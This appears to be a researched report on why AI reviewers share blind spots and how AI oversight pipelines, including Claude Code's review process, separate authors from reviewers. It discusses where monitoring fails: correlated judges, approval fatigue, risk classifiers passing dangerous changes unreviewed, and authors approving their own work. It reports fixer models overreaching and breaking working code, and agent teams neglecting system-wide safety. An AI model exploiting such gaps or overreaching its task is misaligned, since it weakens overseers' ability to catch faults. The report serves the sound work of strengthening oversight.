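This is the number of independent votes whose average would be as steady as the average of the *n* correlated ones. Five votes with a correlation *ρ* of 0.5 are equivalent to 5 / 3, or about 1.7, independent votes. Adding more voters never raises this number above 1 / *ρ*, which is 2 here. The formula assumes that every pair of voters has about the same correlation, and it measures how steady the average is, not how often the majority is right.

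With three or more reviewers, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all of them miss the same defect, as Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* Suppose there are four defects and three reviewers, each of whom misses two. In one case, all three miss the first defect, and each also misses a different one of the other three. In another case, all three catch the first defect, and each also catches a different one of the other three. In both cases, any two reviewers share exactly one miss, the number expected by chance, so every correlation is zero. Yet one defect in four gets past all three reviewers in the first case, and none does in the second.

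### Why separate authors fail together

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The idea comes from hardware, where spare components wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that this doesn't imply that design faults in software are independent too.

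Eckhardt and Lee explained in 1985 why they generally won't be. In their model, each input has a difficulty, *θ*, which is the chance that a program by a randomly chosen author fails on it. The authors work separately, so two programs both fail on a given input with probability *θ*². Averaging over all inputs gives

chance that both fail = mean of *θ*² = (mean of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

The first term is the rate at which both reviewers would fail if their failures were independent. The excess equals the variance of difficulty across inputs, so it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

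The same reasoning applies to reviewers. Suppose a reviewer has a 90% chance of missing each of 25 hard defects and a 10% chance of missing each of 75 easy ones. Each reviewer then misses 30 of the 100 defects on average. Two reviewers working separately will both miss about 20 of the hard defects and one of the easy ones, because they find the same defects hard. If every defect had the same 30% chance of being missed, they would both miss only nine on average, instead of 21.

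Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to authors who deliberately use different methods. Each method has its own difficulties, so the excess becomes the covariance between them, which can be smaller than the variance or even negative. If the second reviewer in the example uses a method that makes a different 25 defects hard, and misses each of those with a probability of 90% and each of the rest with a probability of 10%, only about five defects get past both reviewers, compared with nine if their misses were unrelated. This is the theoretical case for giving human reviewers different reading techniques, but it holds only if the techniques make different defects hard to find.

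### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar data, checked 15 conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. After passing 200 acceptance tests, every program ran on the same million random inputs. Knight and Leveson counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results for an input differed from those of a thoroughly tested reference version.

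The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. The published test statistic implies that independent failures would have produced about 126 inputs on which two or more failed. That statistic, *z*, was 100.51, and a value above 2.33 was enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

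About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. Others forgot one of the two cases when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. Knight and Leveson attribute these faults to gaps in the programmers' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not to the specification. When asked which parts had been hardest, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would predict. Having programmers from two universities didn't help, since every shared fault involved programs from both.

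Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several former students disputed the result. They called the work a small class project with casual methods and too little testing, and argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Identical faults were rare in their own study of six programs in six languages.

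Knight and Leveson answered their critics nearly five years after first presenting the experiment, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They objected that the UCLA study had counted identical faults instead of simultaneous failures. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and a vote goes wrong whether or not the faults are identical. They also argued that the UCLA specification had dictated so much of the design that the programs could hardly differ. A NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, in which one of the critics had taken part, had also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

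This is one side's account, but the point about counting faults is sound, and the NASA result makes it hard to blame the original finding on one class of students. Nobody had compared two processes on the same problem to test the critics' broader claim that a better process would reduce the overlap.

The results for voting also partly supported both sides. The average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed on about 40, a reduction of 94%. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed on about one in a million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of roughly 40. Knight and Leveson argued that nobody should rely on voting for the extreme reliability that aircraft need, not that it was useless. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification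 of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli add that no experiment could justify assuming independence at that level.

### Coding agents repeat the experiment

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to five coding agents running 23 models and asked for programs in three languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the acceptance tests. When these programs were run on a million inputs, two or more failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

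Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For a long, flat triangle, the first circle can be much larger. Using different agents did little to prevent shared failures. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 34 of 52 pairs from the same agent (65%) and 87 of 158 pairs from different agents (55%).

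Majority votes by groups of three again reduced the average number of failures, from 387 to 131. Much of the gain came from outvoting a single bad program, which had 10,469 failures, while the other 47 averaged about 173.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, ran a broader test with 12 models and 224 programming problems. After they discarded programs that failed basic tests, 88% of the rest were fully correct on average, and a majority vote among five raised this to 91%. That gain was 44% of what voting would have achieved if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from one model, the figure was only 24%. Changing the programming language reduced the overlap in failures a little, and changing the prompt made almost no difference. On edge cases, such as the largest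 permitted input, the programs failed together even more often.

These experiments concern authors, but they are also relevant to review. A model that would confuse the two circles when writing a program may well accept the same confusion when reading one. Still, a reviewer can notice a mistake that it would have made itself, so how often authors make the same mistakes doesn't directly measure how often reviewers miss the same ones.

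### How much do models' errors overlap?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. On HELM, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, the models agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly nine wrong options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance.

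When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came from the same company. The difference was 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face, after allowing for factors such as accuracy. On HELM, accuracy mattered more than company. According to the researchers' regression, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average give the same wrong answer about 13 percentage points more often when both are wrong. Models sold by different companies may also be the same model. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between them.

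Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure called CAPA, which compares how often two models agree with how often independent models of the same accuracy would:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If they were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and they would choose the same wrong option on another 1.3%, so we would expect them to agree on 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is 0.42. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models that choose different answers by narrow margins still count as similar.

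Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group that came from different developers. The mistakes of more accurate models were more alike. Harder questions explained little of this trend.

Multiple-choice questions may exaggerate how much the overlap in models' errors grows with capability. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong option close to the truth may attract good models in particular. An error in the answer key would have the same effect, because good models would agree on the right answer and be marked wrong. In Nogueira and colleagues' programming problems, the stronger models' failures were less like other models' failures. So the claim that overlap grows with capability has good support for multiple-choice tests but may not hold for code.

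Even where the trend holds, two better models can miss fewer defects together. If two reviewers each miss 10% of defects and their misses have a correlation of 0.8, 8.2% of defects get past both, compared with 19.5% in the earlier example. But the second reviewer catches only 18% of the defects the first missed, so it adds less.

Two newer studies compare models from the same family (a line of related models) with models from different families. Chen tested 15 models on a hard set of multiple-choice questions and on an easier, mixed set. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge true and false claims. They compared families using probes, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal state whether the model treats a claim as true. The last column below uses the earlier formula to show what the difference would mean for two reviewers who each miss 30% of defects.

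| Test | Correlation within families | Correlation across families | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second would catch, within → across |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, hard questions | 0.402 | 0.380 | 42% → 43% |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.528 | 0.459 | 33% → 38% |
| Gorbett and colleagues, first type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 | 45% → 52% |
| Gorbett and colleagues, second type of probe | 0.42 | 0.35 | 41% → 46% |

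Pairing models from different families helps a little in every row, but the result stays well below the 70% that independence would give. Gorbett and colleagues also counted how often both models accepted the same false claim. With the first type of probe, the rate was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With the second, it was higher across families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4% within them. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn far more by testing a particular pair than by checking who made the models.

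### What the overlap does to judges and panels

If a judge and an author share a wrong belief, the judge marks the author's mistake as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judging models overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. In a study by Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, where the researchers could check the answers, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model 41%. All nine judges in the study favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

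Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label was the one most of 100 people chose. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, which made the nine votes equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with an expected number of less than one if their errors had been independent.

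The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. On two similar tests, the best member beat the panel, 84.2% to 77.7% and 91.2% to 88.7%. But the best member wasn't the same model on every test, and someone choosing a judge doesn't know in advance which one will be best. People also disagree on many of the items, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that differ from the human majority's.

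Chen looked for questions that every model gets wrong, because a vote that picks one of the models' answers can't get those right. In a larger pool of 67 models, all of them failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems. A statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the true rate is uncertain, but like the example of the four defects, the gap suggests that pairwise figures can make a large panel look safer than it is.

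### A bound that depends on its assumptions

Brilliant (2026), in *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs*, uses information theory to work out what follows if an author and a reviewer share blind spots. Mutual information, written *I*, measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let *T* be whether an answer is correct, *G* the answer itself, *S* the reviewer's score for it, and *Z* a variable for the blind spots that the author and reviewer share. Brilliant's bound is

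*I*(*T*; *S* | *G*) ≤ *I*(*T*; *Z* | *G*)

Once we have seen the answer, the reviewer's score can't add more information about whether the answer is right than the shared blind spots contain.

The proof is short and relies mainly on one assumption. Brilliant assumes that the score adds no information about *T* for someone who already knows *G* and *Z*. The score alone can't carry more information than the score and the blind spots together, which under this assumption carry no more than the blind spots alone. The same limit applies to any number of repeated self-critiques, provided that all their scores together add nothing once *G* and *Z* are known. Ten approvals from such a reviewer may therefore provide less evidence than they seem to.

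The assumption rules out a reviewer that can independently check the answer against the question, for example by running a test. It may also rule out a model that solves the problem again, but that is an empirical question. Brilliant acknowledges two further limits. Unless someone defines the blind spots in advance, *Z* can stand for anything that the score and the truth have in common, and the bound becomes trivial. The right-hand side may also be large, which would allow a very informative reviewer, and Brilliant hasn't shown that it is small for any real model. The result therefore explains how self-critique could fail to add evidence, but doesn't prove that it does.

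The February version of *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* includes a simpler calculation without a hidden variable. If a reviewer accepts 99% of wrong answers, its approval carries at most 0.014 bits of evidence. If the author is right 70% of the time, an answer this reviewer approves is at most 70.2% likely to be right. With a reviewer that accepts 30% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones, that figure would be 87.5%. A team can measure these acceptance rates without a theory of blind spots, because they follow from the reviewer's recall and false rejection rate.

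The February version also suggested that a fresh session with the same model partly resets its blind spots. In the April version, Brilliant calls this an engineering heuristic that the theory doesn't support. This is the safer position, because a new session doesn't change the model's parameters.

### Different or better?

A poor reviewer will rarely share the author's insights or catch the same defects as the first reviewer, so its errors can look independent. The next table uses the same formula to compare four invented second reviewers when the first reviewer misses 30 of 100 defects.

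| Second reviewer | Misses alone | Correlation with the first | Missed by both | Defects added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better but similar | 10 | 0.5 | 9.9 | 20.1 |
| Equally good and similar | 30 | 0.5 | 19.5 | 10.5 |
| Weak but unrelated | 70 | 0 | 21 | 9 |
| Very weak and unrelated | 98 | 0 | 29.4 | 0.6 |

The better reviewer adds about twice as much as the weak, unrelated one, despite a correlation of 0.5. The reviewer in the last row resembles the small Llama model in Tanveer's experiment, which came from another family but rejected almost nothing. The table leaves out false alarms, and a weak reviewer may raise many of them.

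In several of the experiments, greater accuracy helped even when errors were no more independent. When Gorbett and colleagues used probes to read the models' internal states instead of using their written answers, joint acceptance of false claims fell from 13.3% to 9.1%. The correlation of errors didn't fall, so the whole gain came from greater accuracy. Nogueira and colleagues found that voting helped five programs from the same model less than five from a mix of models, but the same-model groups were still right more often, 94% of the time against 91%. That may be partly because strong models supplied more of the programs that passed the basic tests, and so more of the possible groups of five.

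Chen reports that when models are equally good, a mixed group beats repeated answers from a single one. But in the same study, combining models rarely beat the best single model unless something about the question showed which model to trust. Goel and colleagues found that in training, a strong model learned more from a weaker model's labels when the two made different mistakes, though this correlation doesn't prove that the difference was the cause.

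A team choosing a second reviewer can give each candidate a sample of past work with known defects and count how many it catches that the current reviewer missed. This count reflects both the candidate's skill and how much its mistakes overlap with the current reviewer's, so the team doesn't have to decide in advance whether to favor a better model or a more different one. The team should also count the candidate's false alarms on correct work and, where it can, use defects that arose naturally, because planted ones may be easier to see.

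A team without known answers can still partly check whether two models share errors. Gorbett and colleagues give both models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false one, the check can't distinguish them from two models that are both right. Depending on the models and the data, the check exposed 30% to 78% of the errors that two models' written answers shared, after an adjustment for their tendency to say yes. The check therefore gives only a minimum for shared errors, and a team that finds no contradictions can't conclude that its reviewers fail independently.

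## What must an AI oversight pipeline separate before review adds information?

An AI oversight pipeline is the series of checks that AI-written work goes through before people rely on it. A reviewer model can add little information even when it comes from a different company than the author model. If it reads the author's explanation first, relies on the author's tests and lets the author decide which objections count, it will mostly agree with the author. Designers can separate the reviewer from the author in five ways, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

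| Separation | What it removes | What it costs | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The author's reasoning, and a model's leniency towards its own turns | Knowledge of what the work is for | Experiments, with mixed results on defects found |
| Model | Some of the blind spots that come from training | A second supplier and more objections to sort | Experiments on shared errors, and one developer's logs |
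| Evidence | Dependence on a model's opinion | Building the checks and protecting them from the author | Experiments, the strongest support of the five |
| Finding from fixing | Unreviewed repairs, and repairs that go beyond the fault | Criticism can get lost before it changes the work | Analogy with inspection, and a few small tests |
| Authority to approve | The author's power to pass its own work | Waiting time and people's attention | Mostly analogy |

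### A pipeline in use

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and Claude now writes about 90% of its code. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describes with two co-authors how the team checks that code. A typical change goes through these steps:

1. Claude runs the tests, the build and a linter, which is a program that flags suspicious code. A second agent then reads the change in a fresh session.
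2. Once the change becomes a pull request, the project's automated checks run on it. A failure blocks the merge.
3. Several agents search for bugs in parallel, and other agents vote on each finding. A separate pass looks for security faults. An open finding from either review also blocks the merge.
4. A classifier sorts the change by risk and decides whether no person, one person or two people must approve it. Some parts of the code always need a person.
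5. The automated checks run again on the latest version of the code with the change applied.
6. Anthropic's employees use the new version before the public does, and the team can switch off or undo a faulty change quickly.

*Claude Reviewing Claude*, a reply by the developer paddo (2026), picks out three further rules. An agent's approval never counts as a person's. The AI reviewer stops after three rounds on one change and asks the author to rethink it. The team turns every past incident into a test case for the reviewer, and keeps a new prompt, tool or model only if it raises the reviewer's score.

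Between June and September 2026, the number of changes the team merged more than doubled, and the share it had to revert, or undo, fell by more than 40%. The number of reverts may still have risen. For example, if a team goes from reverting 50 of 1,000 changes (5%) in one month to 60 of 2,000 (3%) in a later one, the share falls by 40% but the number of reverts rises by 10. Even so, lowering the share while the volume doubles is a good result, and a review process that had stopped working probably wouldn't have produced it.

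The figures can't show which layer helped, because every layer was applied to the same changes. Measuring the effect of the fresh-session review, for example, would require comparing two similar sets of changes, only one of which had received it. Newer versions of Claude may also have written better code, or the extra changes may have been smaller and safer than the old ones. A team will also revert less, without having released fewer faults, if it more often switches faulty features off or repairs them with another change.

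An earlier figure comes closer to isolating one layer. In March, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reported that the share of changes receiving substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% with the team of reviewing agents. But this counts comments, which may not identify real defects. At Lucent, only 13% of the issues that reviewers raised were true defects. Anthropic sells the review system, so it has a commercial interest in both sets of figures.

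### Separate contexts

The team's first AI reviewer is Claude in a fresh session. The experiments on self-attribution bias support this choice, though in *Cross-Context Review* a fresh session did not clearly beat a single review in the original conversation.

A fresh reviewer still needs to know what the work is for, and a written brief can explain that without including the author's argument. UT Austin course slides on cross-model verification describe a setup in which the reviewer gets a record of the change, read-only access to the code, and instructions on what to inspect and what counts as acceptable. The slides are teaching material, not evidence, but the setup follows fairly directly from the experiments.

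In a lesson for organisations, Anthropic recommends that a technical lead write the review policy in a file kept with the code. Reviewing agents then look for bugs and security faults, and compare the change with its specification, its implementation plan and the project's design principles. However, if the author misunderstood the task when planning, the code may follow the plan and still be wrong. CHECKER's code, for example, followed a design that banned full stops from surnames. The person's original request is a safer standard because it came before the misunderstanding.

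The agents that search for bugs in parallel are also separate from one another. According to Anthropic's documentation, they specialise in different kinds of problem, such as logic errors or security weaknesses, and read the change in the context of the whole code base. They resemble a team of inspectors who search alone and then combine their lists. It is less certain that specialised instructions help such a team, because the experiments on people gave conflicting results.

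### Separate models

After the search, other agents vote on each finding. Unlike the inspection meetings that tended to drop a defect only one person had noticed, this vote requires each agent to judge a specific claim, so a bug that only one agent found can be kept if the others confirm it. But if all the voters are copies of one model, their errors are probably correlated, and five votes may provide no more information than two independent ones.

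A vote also adds nothing if the voters always agree. The developer behind alexop.dev built a similar review process, and its first version confirmed 43 of 43 findings. The findings may all have been right, but the developer concluded that the check was theatre. In the new version, a stronger model tries to refute each finding on its own, and the process keeps only findings that survive. This should raise precision but may discard real bugs that are hard to prove.

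The strongest objection to the Claude Code team's process is that every reviewer in it is Claude. paddo argues that if Claude has a blind spot, all five reviewers share it. In paddo's own process, Claude reviews a change, then a model from another company (Codex, Grok or Gemini) reviews the same change, and Claude checks the second model's findings.

Between 20 September and 27 October, paddo's logs recorded 597 reviews by a second model. paddo could match 51 of them to an earlier Claude review of the same change. In 45 of those 51, the second model found at least one bug that held up, and in 29 it found a serious one. One bug counted a refund twice after a payment service timed out. Another let one user read another user's files. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong.

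paddo calls the numbers rough and lists several reasons:

- Claude reviewed at medium effort, so a more thorough Claude review might have caught some of the bugs.
- Some code changed between the two reviews, so a few bugs were new.
- One large pull request produced 12 of the 29 reviews with serious finds.
- A small model extracted the counts from the reports, and paddo only spot-checked them.

The 51 reviews also covered far fewer than 51 different changes. The 44 serious bugs came from about ten changes, so the 29 reviews are not 29 independent pieces of evidence. Claude decided which findings held up, so if it has blind spots, it may have dismissed some correct findings.

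A more basic problem is that paddo did not run a second Claude review for comparison. A single review can miss most of the defects, as in *Cross-Context Review*, leaving many for the same model to find on another pass. The logs support having a second review, but can't show how much of the benefit came from changing the model. They also don't test Anthropic's process, which uses several searching agents and a vote, whereas paddo used one review.

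paddo's benchmark bears more directly on blind spots because it includes repeated runs. When models re-created real changes to a working product, Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. GPT-6 Sol left out the same instruction to users in all four of its runs, which Claude Sonnet never did in 80. On another change, no model from any company passed. These are selected examples of models as authors, but they show that some mistakes persist however often the same model tries again.

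The controlled studies of correlated errors suggest a smaller average benefit from changing the model family. In Tanveer's olympiad experiment, cross-family review raised the average from 668 tokens a problem to 3,511, while self-review raised it to 2,207. But cross-family review corrected more answers, so each extra correct answer took about as many tokens, roughly 24,000 against 26,000 for self-review. Tanveer also cites *AgentCARD*, in which teams of different models were up to 44% more accurate than teams of one model at the same cost. That gain may not come from different blind spots, because mixed teams can give the hardest job to the most suitable model.

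### Separate evidence

The Claude Code team gives Claude a check to run, such as a test or a comparison of a screenshot with the design, and asks it to show the output. A reviewer who sees the output no longer has to take Claude's word that the check ran. But the output is useful only if the check is good, and most of the failed repairs by commercial coding agents had passed the agents' own checks.

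The evidence also has to be separate from the author. The automated checks on a pull request partly achieve this, because they include tests that existed before the author started work. They lose that advantage if the author can edit them along with the code. According to paddo, a person must always approve changes to some parts of Claude Code. These include billing, the update installer and the files that control its automated checks, so the rule protects the evidence as well as the product.

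This separation has the best experimental support of the five, from the studies of tests and proof checkers. It is also the hardest to extend, because somebody has to decide what a correct result would be, and for a question of design or policy there may be no test or proof checker to run.

The reviewer can also be checked, by scoring it on past incidents. Fagan's inspectors had a ranking of recent errors to guide their search. The Claude Code team also uses past incidents to test whether a new version of the reviewer would have caught them. A team can then drop a prompt that sounds persuasive but doesn't help the reviewer catch problems.

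The score has limits, though. Incidents are faults that somebody noticed, so the set omits undiscovered ones. If the set contains only faulty changes, a reviewer could raise its score by objecting to everything, so the set should also include good changes. If the team repeatedly chooses prompts by their score on the same cases, the reviewer may do better on old incidents than on new ones.

### Separate finding from fixing

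Fagan's inspectors recorded defects and left the repairs to the author. The same rule appears in UT Austin's slides, where only the builder can write to the code. A reviewer that can edit the work may introduce new faults in a version that nobody has reviewed.

A model that fixes code can introduce errors even when the review finding it acts on is correct. Imbue (2026), an AI company, gave the findings from Claude's code review to a model to fix. Most of the work scored the same on the tests afterward, but in one task the model changed more than the finding called for and broke working code. Imbue calls this overreach and reports that it was common among the failures it saw. It then compared full review comments of more than 6,000 characters with summaries of under 1,000, and concluded that the extra detail enabled overreach.

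This was a small test by one company, but it suggests a simple precaution similar to IBM's 5% rule. A pipeline could send a change back for a full review when the fix is much larger than the finding required.

Giving criticism to a separate reviewer creates the opposite risk, that the criticism has no effect. Tanveer describes a study in which Yang and colleagues compared two ways of organising the same models on 4,181 olympiad mathematics problems. In one, a planner, an executor and a reviewer worked in sequence. In the other, the models discussed their answers as peers, each seeing what the others wrote. The reviewer's objections were right 86.1% of the time, compared with 64.4% for objections in the discussion. The sequence still solved fewer problems, because its useful critiques were less likely to change the answer that went forward.

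*Precise but Uncoupled*, which probably reports the same experiments, found the same gap in how often critiques were used. A more precise reviewer can therefore contribute less. The comparison was controlled, but the two arrangements differed in more than the reviewer's position. Peers who discuss a problem also see each other's solutions, which may help them even when the criticism is poor.

The Claude Code team lets an open finding block the merge, so the author can't ignore it. Blocking can also lead an author to give in to mistaken objections and damage correct work, so there has to be a way to dismiss a mistaken finding. If only the author can dismiss findings, the author regains much of the control that the review was meant to remove.

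Blocking can also keep two agents busy indefinitely. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one of the team's pull requests went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, and that a reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. paddo saw something similar on the large pull request in the logs, where each round of review turned up more refund bugs, and suspects that the previous round's fixes caused some of them.

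The break-even formula supports a cap on review rounds because each round gives the reviewer another chance to damage what is already right, and the easiest real bugs tend to be fixed first. The formula doesn't show that three is the right limit. But a change that still has serious findings after several rounds probably has a faulty design, which another small repair won't fix.

### Separate authority

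In Fagan's inspections, a moderator who had not written the work decided whether it could move on. Most AI review products leave that decision with people. Anthropic's documentation says that its review product's findings neither approve nor block a change, and Anthropic's lesson for organisations still requires approval from a code owner, the person responsible for that part of the code. On the Claude Code team, however, AI reviewers' findings can stop a merge.

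The rule that an agent's approval never counts as a person's matters only where a person must approve. Changes in the lowest risk tier do not need a person's approval, so their release depends on the combined result of the automated checks. The classifier that assigns the tiers is therefore one of the most important reviewers in the pipeline. If it classifies a dangerous change as trivial, the change may be released without anyone looking at it. The fixed list of sensitive files limits this risk, but only for dangers the team has thought of.

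The person may not be independent either. Wang says the team aims to merge most changes with at most one human in the loop, who can be the author. When Claude writes the code, that human is the one who asked for it and presumably wants it finished. Inspection rules would not have let such a person make the final decision.

Requiring more approvals is not an easy remedy because people stop reading what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users accept 93% of the agent's requests to run a command or change a file, and warns of approval fatigue. This doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests may be harmless, but if a person approves nearly everything, their approval carries little information about any one request. Asking people about fewer, riskier changes is reasonable, provided the risk tiers are accurate.

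Hardly any of this comes from controlled experiments on who approves AI-written work. The case rests on inspection practice and on the argument that an author who can approve its own work can make every other check optional. The LeadDev survey suggests that this argument already applies to many organisations.

### Who is responsible for the whole?

Adding reviewers can make each one less likely to act. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and the best-known example is bystanders who don't help in an emergency because others are present. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teams of AI agents behave similarly, using five Claude models.

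In the main task, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and spend at most $1,000 per patient on average, but no program could do both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the budget allowed for treating at most 14 of the 100 test patients, but 28 had sepsis. The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, each responsible for one part of the program.

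With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

Review did not reliably close the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving every coder a reviewer, having coders review each other, and having the manager review everything. A coder could not finish a part until the reviewer approved it. The researchers then repeated all three with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None of the six versions brought the teams back to the level of a single agent, and neither did telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety.

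Naming one coder as safety lead and having the manager write a safety document for the whole team worked best. The lead could change any file and had to make sure the finished program met the safety goal. The lead alone was effective with three of the five models, while the document alone helped a little and inconsistently.

To find out why, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed the harm to patients and tried to fix it. Averaged across the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. Adjusting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, which was no longer statistically significant. The behaviours accounted for 76% of the benefit of the safety lead, but only 6% of the benefit of the document. The document seems to have made the coders more cautious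 without making them check more.

This supports diffusion of responsibility as the main cause, though less firmly than the percentages alone would. The researchers assigned the team structures but not the behaviours, so something else could have influenced both checking and safety. The model that read the transcripts also knew each run's outcome in advance. It had to quote evidence for everything it recorded, which limits the bias from knowing the outcome but may not remove it.

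A second task gave weaker support. Agents built a program to recommend news articles and had to balance views against misinformation. The gap between teams and single agents ranged from 3 to 17 points, and this time Mythos Preview had the smallest. The lead and the document together nearly closed the gap for every model except Opus 4.6, but the three behaviours consistently explained part of it only for Opus 4.7.

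The results show that dividing up the work, and even the reviewing, can leave nobody looking at the whole. They don't show that teams with a safety lead wrote better programs, because "safer" in both tasks means choosing the cautious side of a trade-off, and a program that treated every patient would have a perfect safety score.

The safety lead also breaks the rule above against having the same agent find and fix faults. The role is compatible with that rule if the lead's repairs go through the same review as anyone else's. Unlike a reviewer confined to one part, the lead has a duty to test the finished system and the power to have its faults corrected.

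### Independent organisations

In another of their tests, on consulting proposals, Srinivasan and colleagues placed an ethics lead outside the team's chain of command. With Opus 4.1, the team's proposals then scored higher on ethics than a single agent's, at least according to a Claude model that judged them. Engineers have long used a similar arrangement among people, called independent verification and validation. The standard IEEE 1012 distinguishes three kinds of independence:

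- Technical independence means that the reviewers did not take part in development, and form their own understanding of the problem.
- Managerial independence means that a separate organisation decides what to examine and how, and can report its findings without the developer's permission.
- Financial independence means that the developer does not control the reviewers' budget.

By these definitions, a fresh session gives a limited form of technical independence. The Claude Code team's process has no managerial or financial independence, since one company chooses the reviewers, sets the rules and pays for everything. This is normal for ordinary software, but it matters more when a company's own checks are supposed to reassure the public.

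NASA has had a separate facility for independent verification since 1993, a precedent for keeping reviewers outside the project they examine. Measuring the effect of independence itself would require comparing outside reviewers with equally skilled reviewers inside the project. That comparison is difficult because there are few space missions and they differ widely.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require the largest AI developers to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Department of Commerce. It would cover companies with revenues above $5 billion that have spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. The verifier would assess whether the company adequately manages catastrophic risks, including those from models it uses only internally. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than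 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage.

Several provisions match the separations an oversight pipeline needs. The verifier could see unredacted records and question staff, so it would not have to rely on the developer's summary, and it would have to report any limits on its access. It would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not edit the findings first. The verifier would recommend corrections and the developer would make them.

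The Secretary of Commerce, rather than either of them, would have the power to suspend a model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary. A provisional suspension order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding.

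Financial independence is the weakest part, because the developer would choose and retain its own verifier, and a verifier that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. The bill tries to counter this by requiring verifiers to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry. A verifier could lose its licence if it stopped being independent, or if models it had verified proved inadequately protected. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether the verifiers remained independent.

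The threat of losing a licence could also make verifiers too strict. A verifier would keep its licence after a failure if it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate correction, so it would have a reason to list every weakness it could think of, much as a model asked for faults tends to find them. A long list with low precision would protect the verifier but do little to help the developer decide what to fix first.

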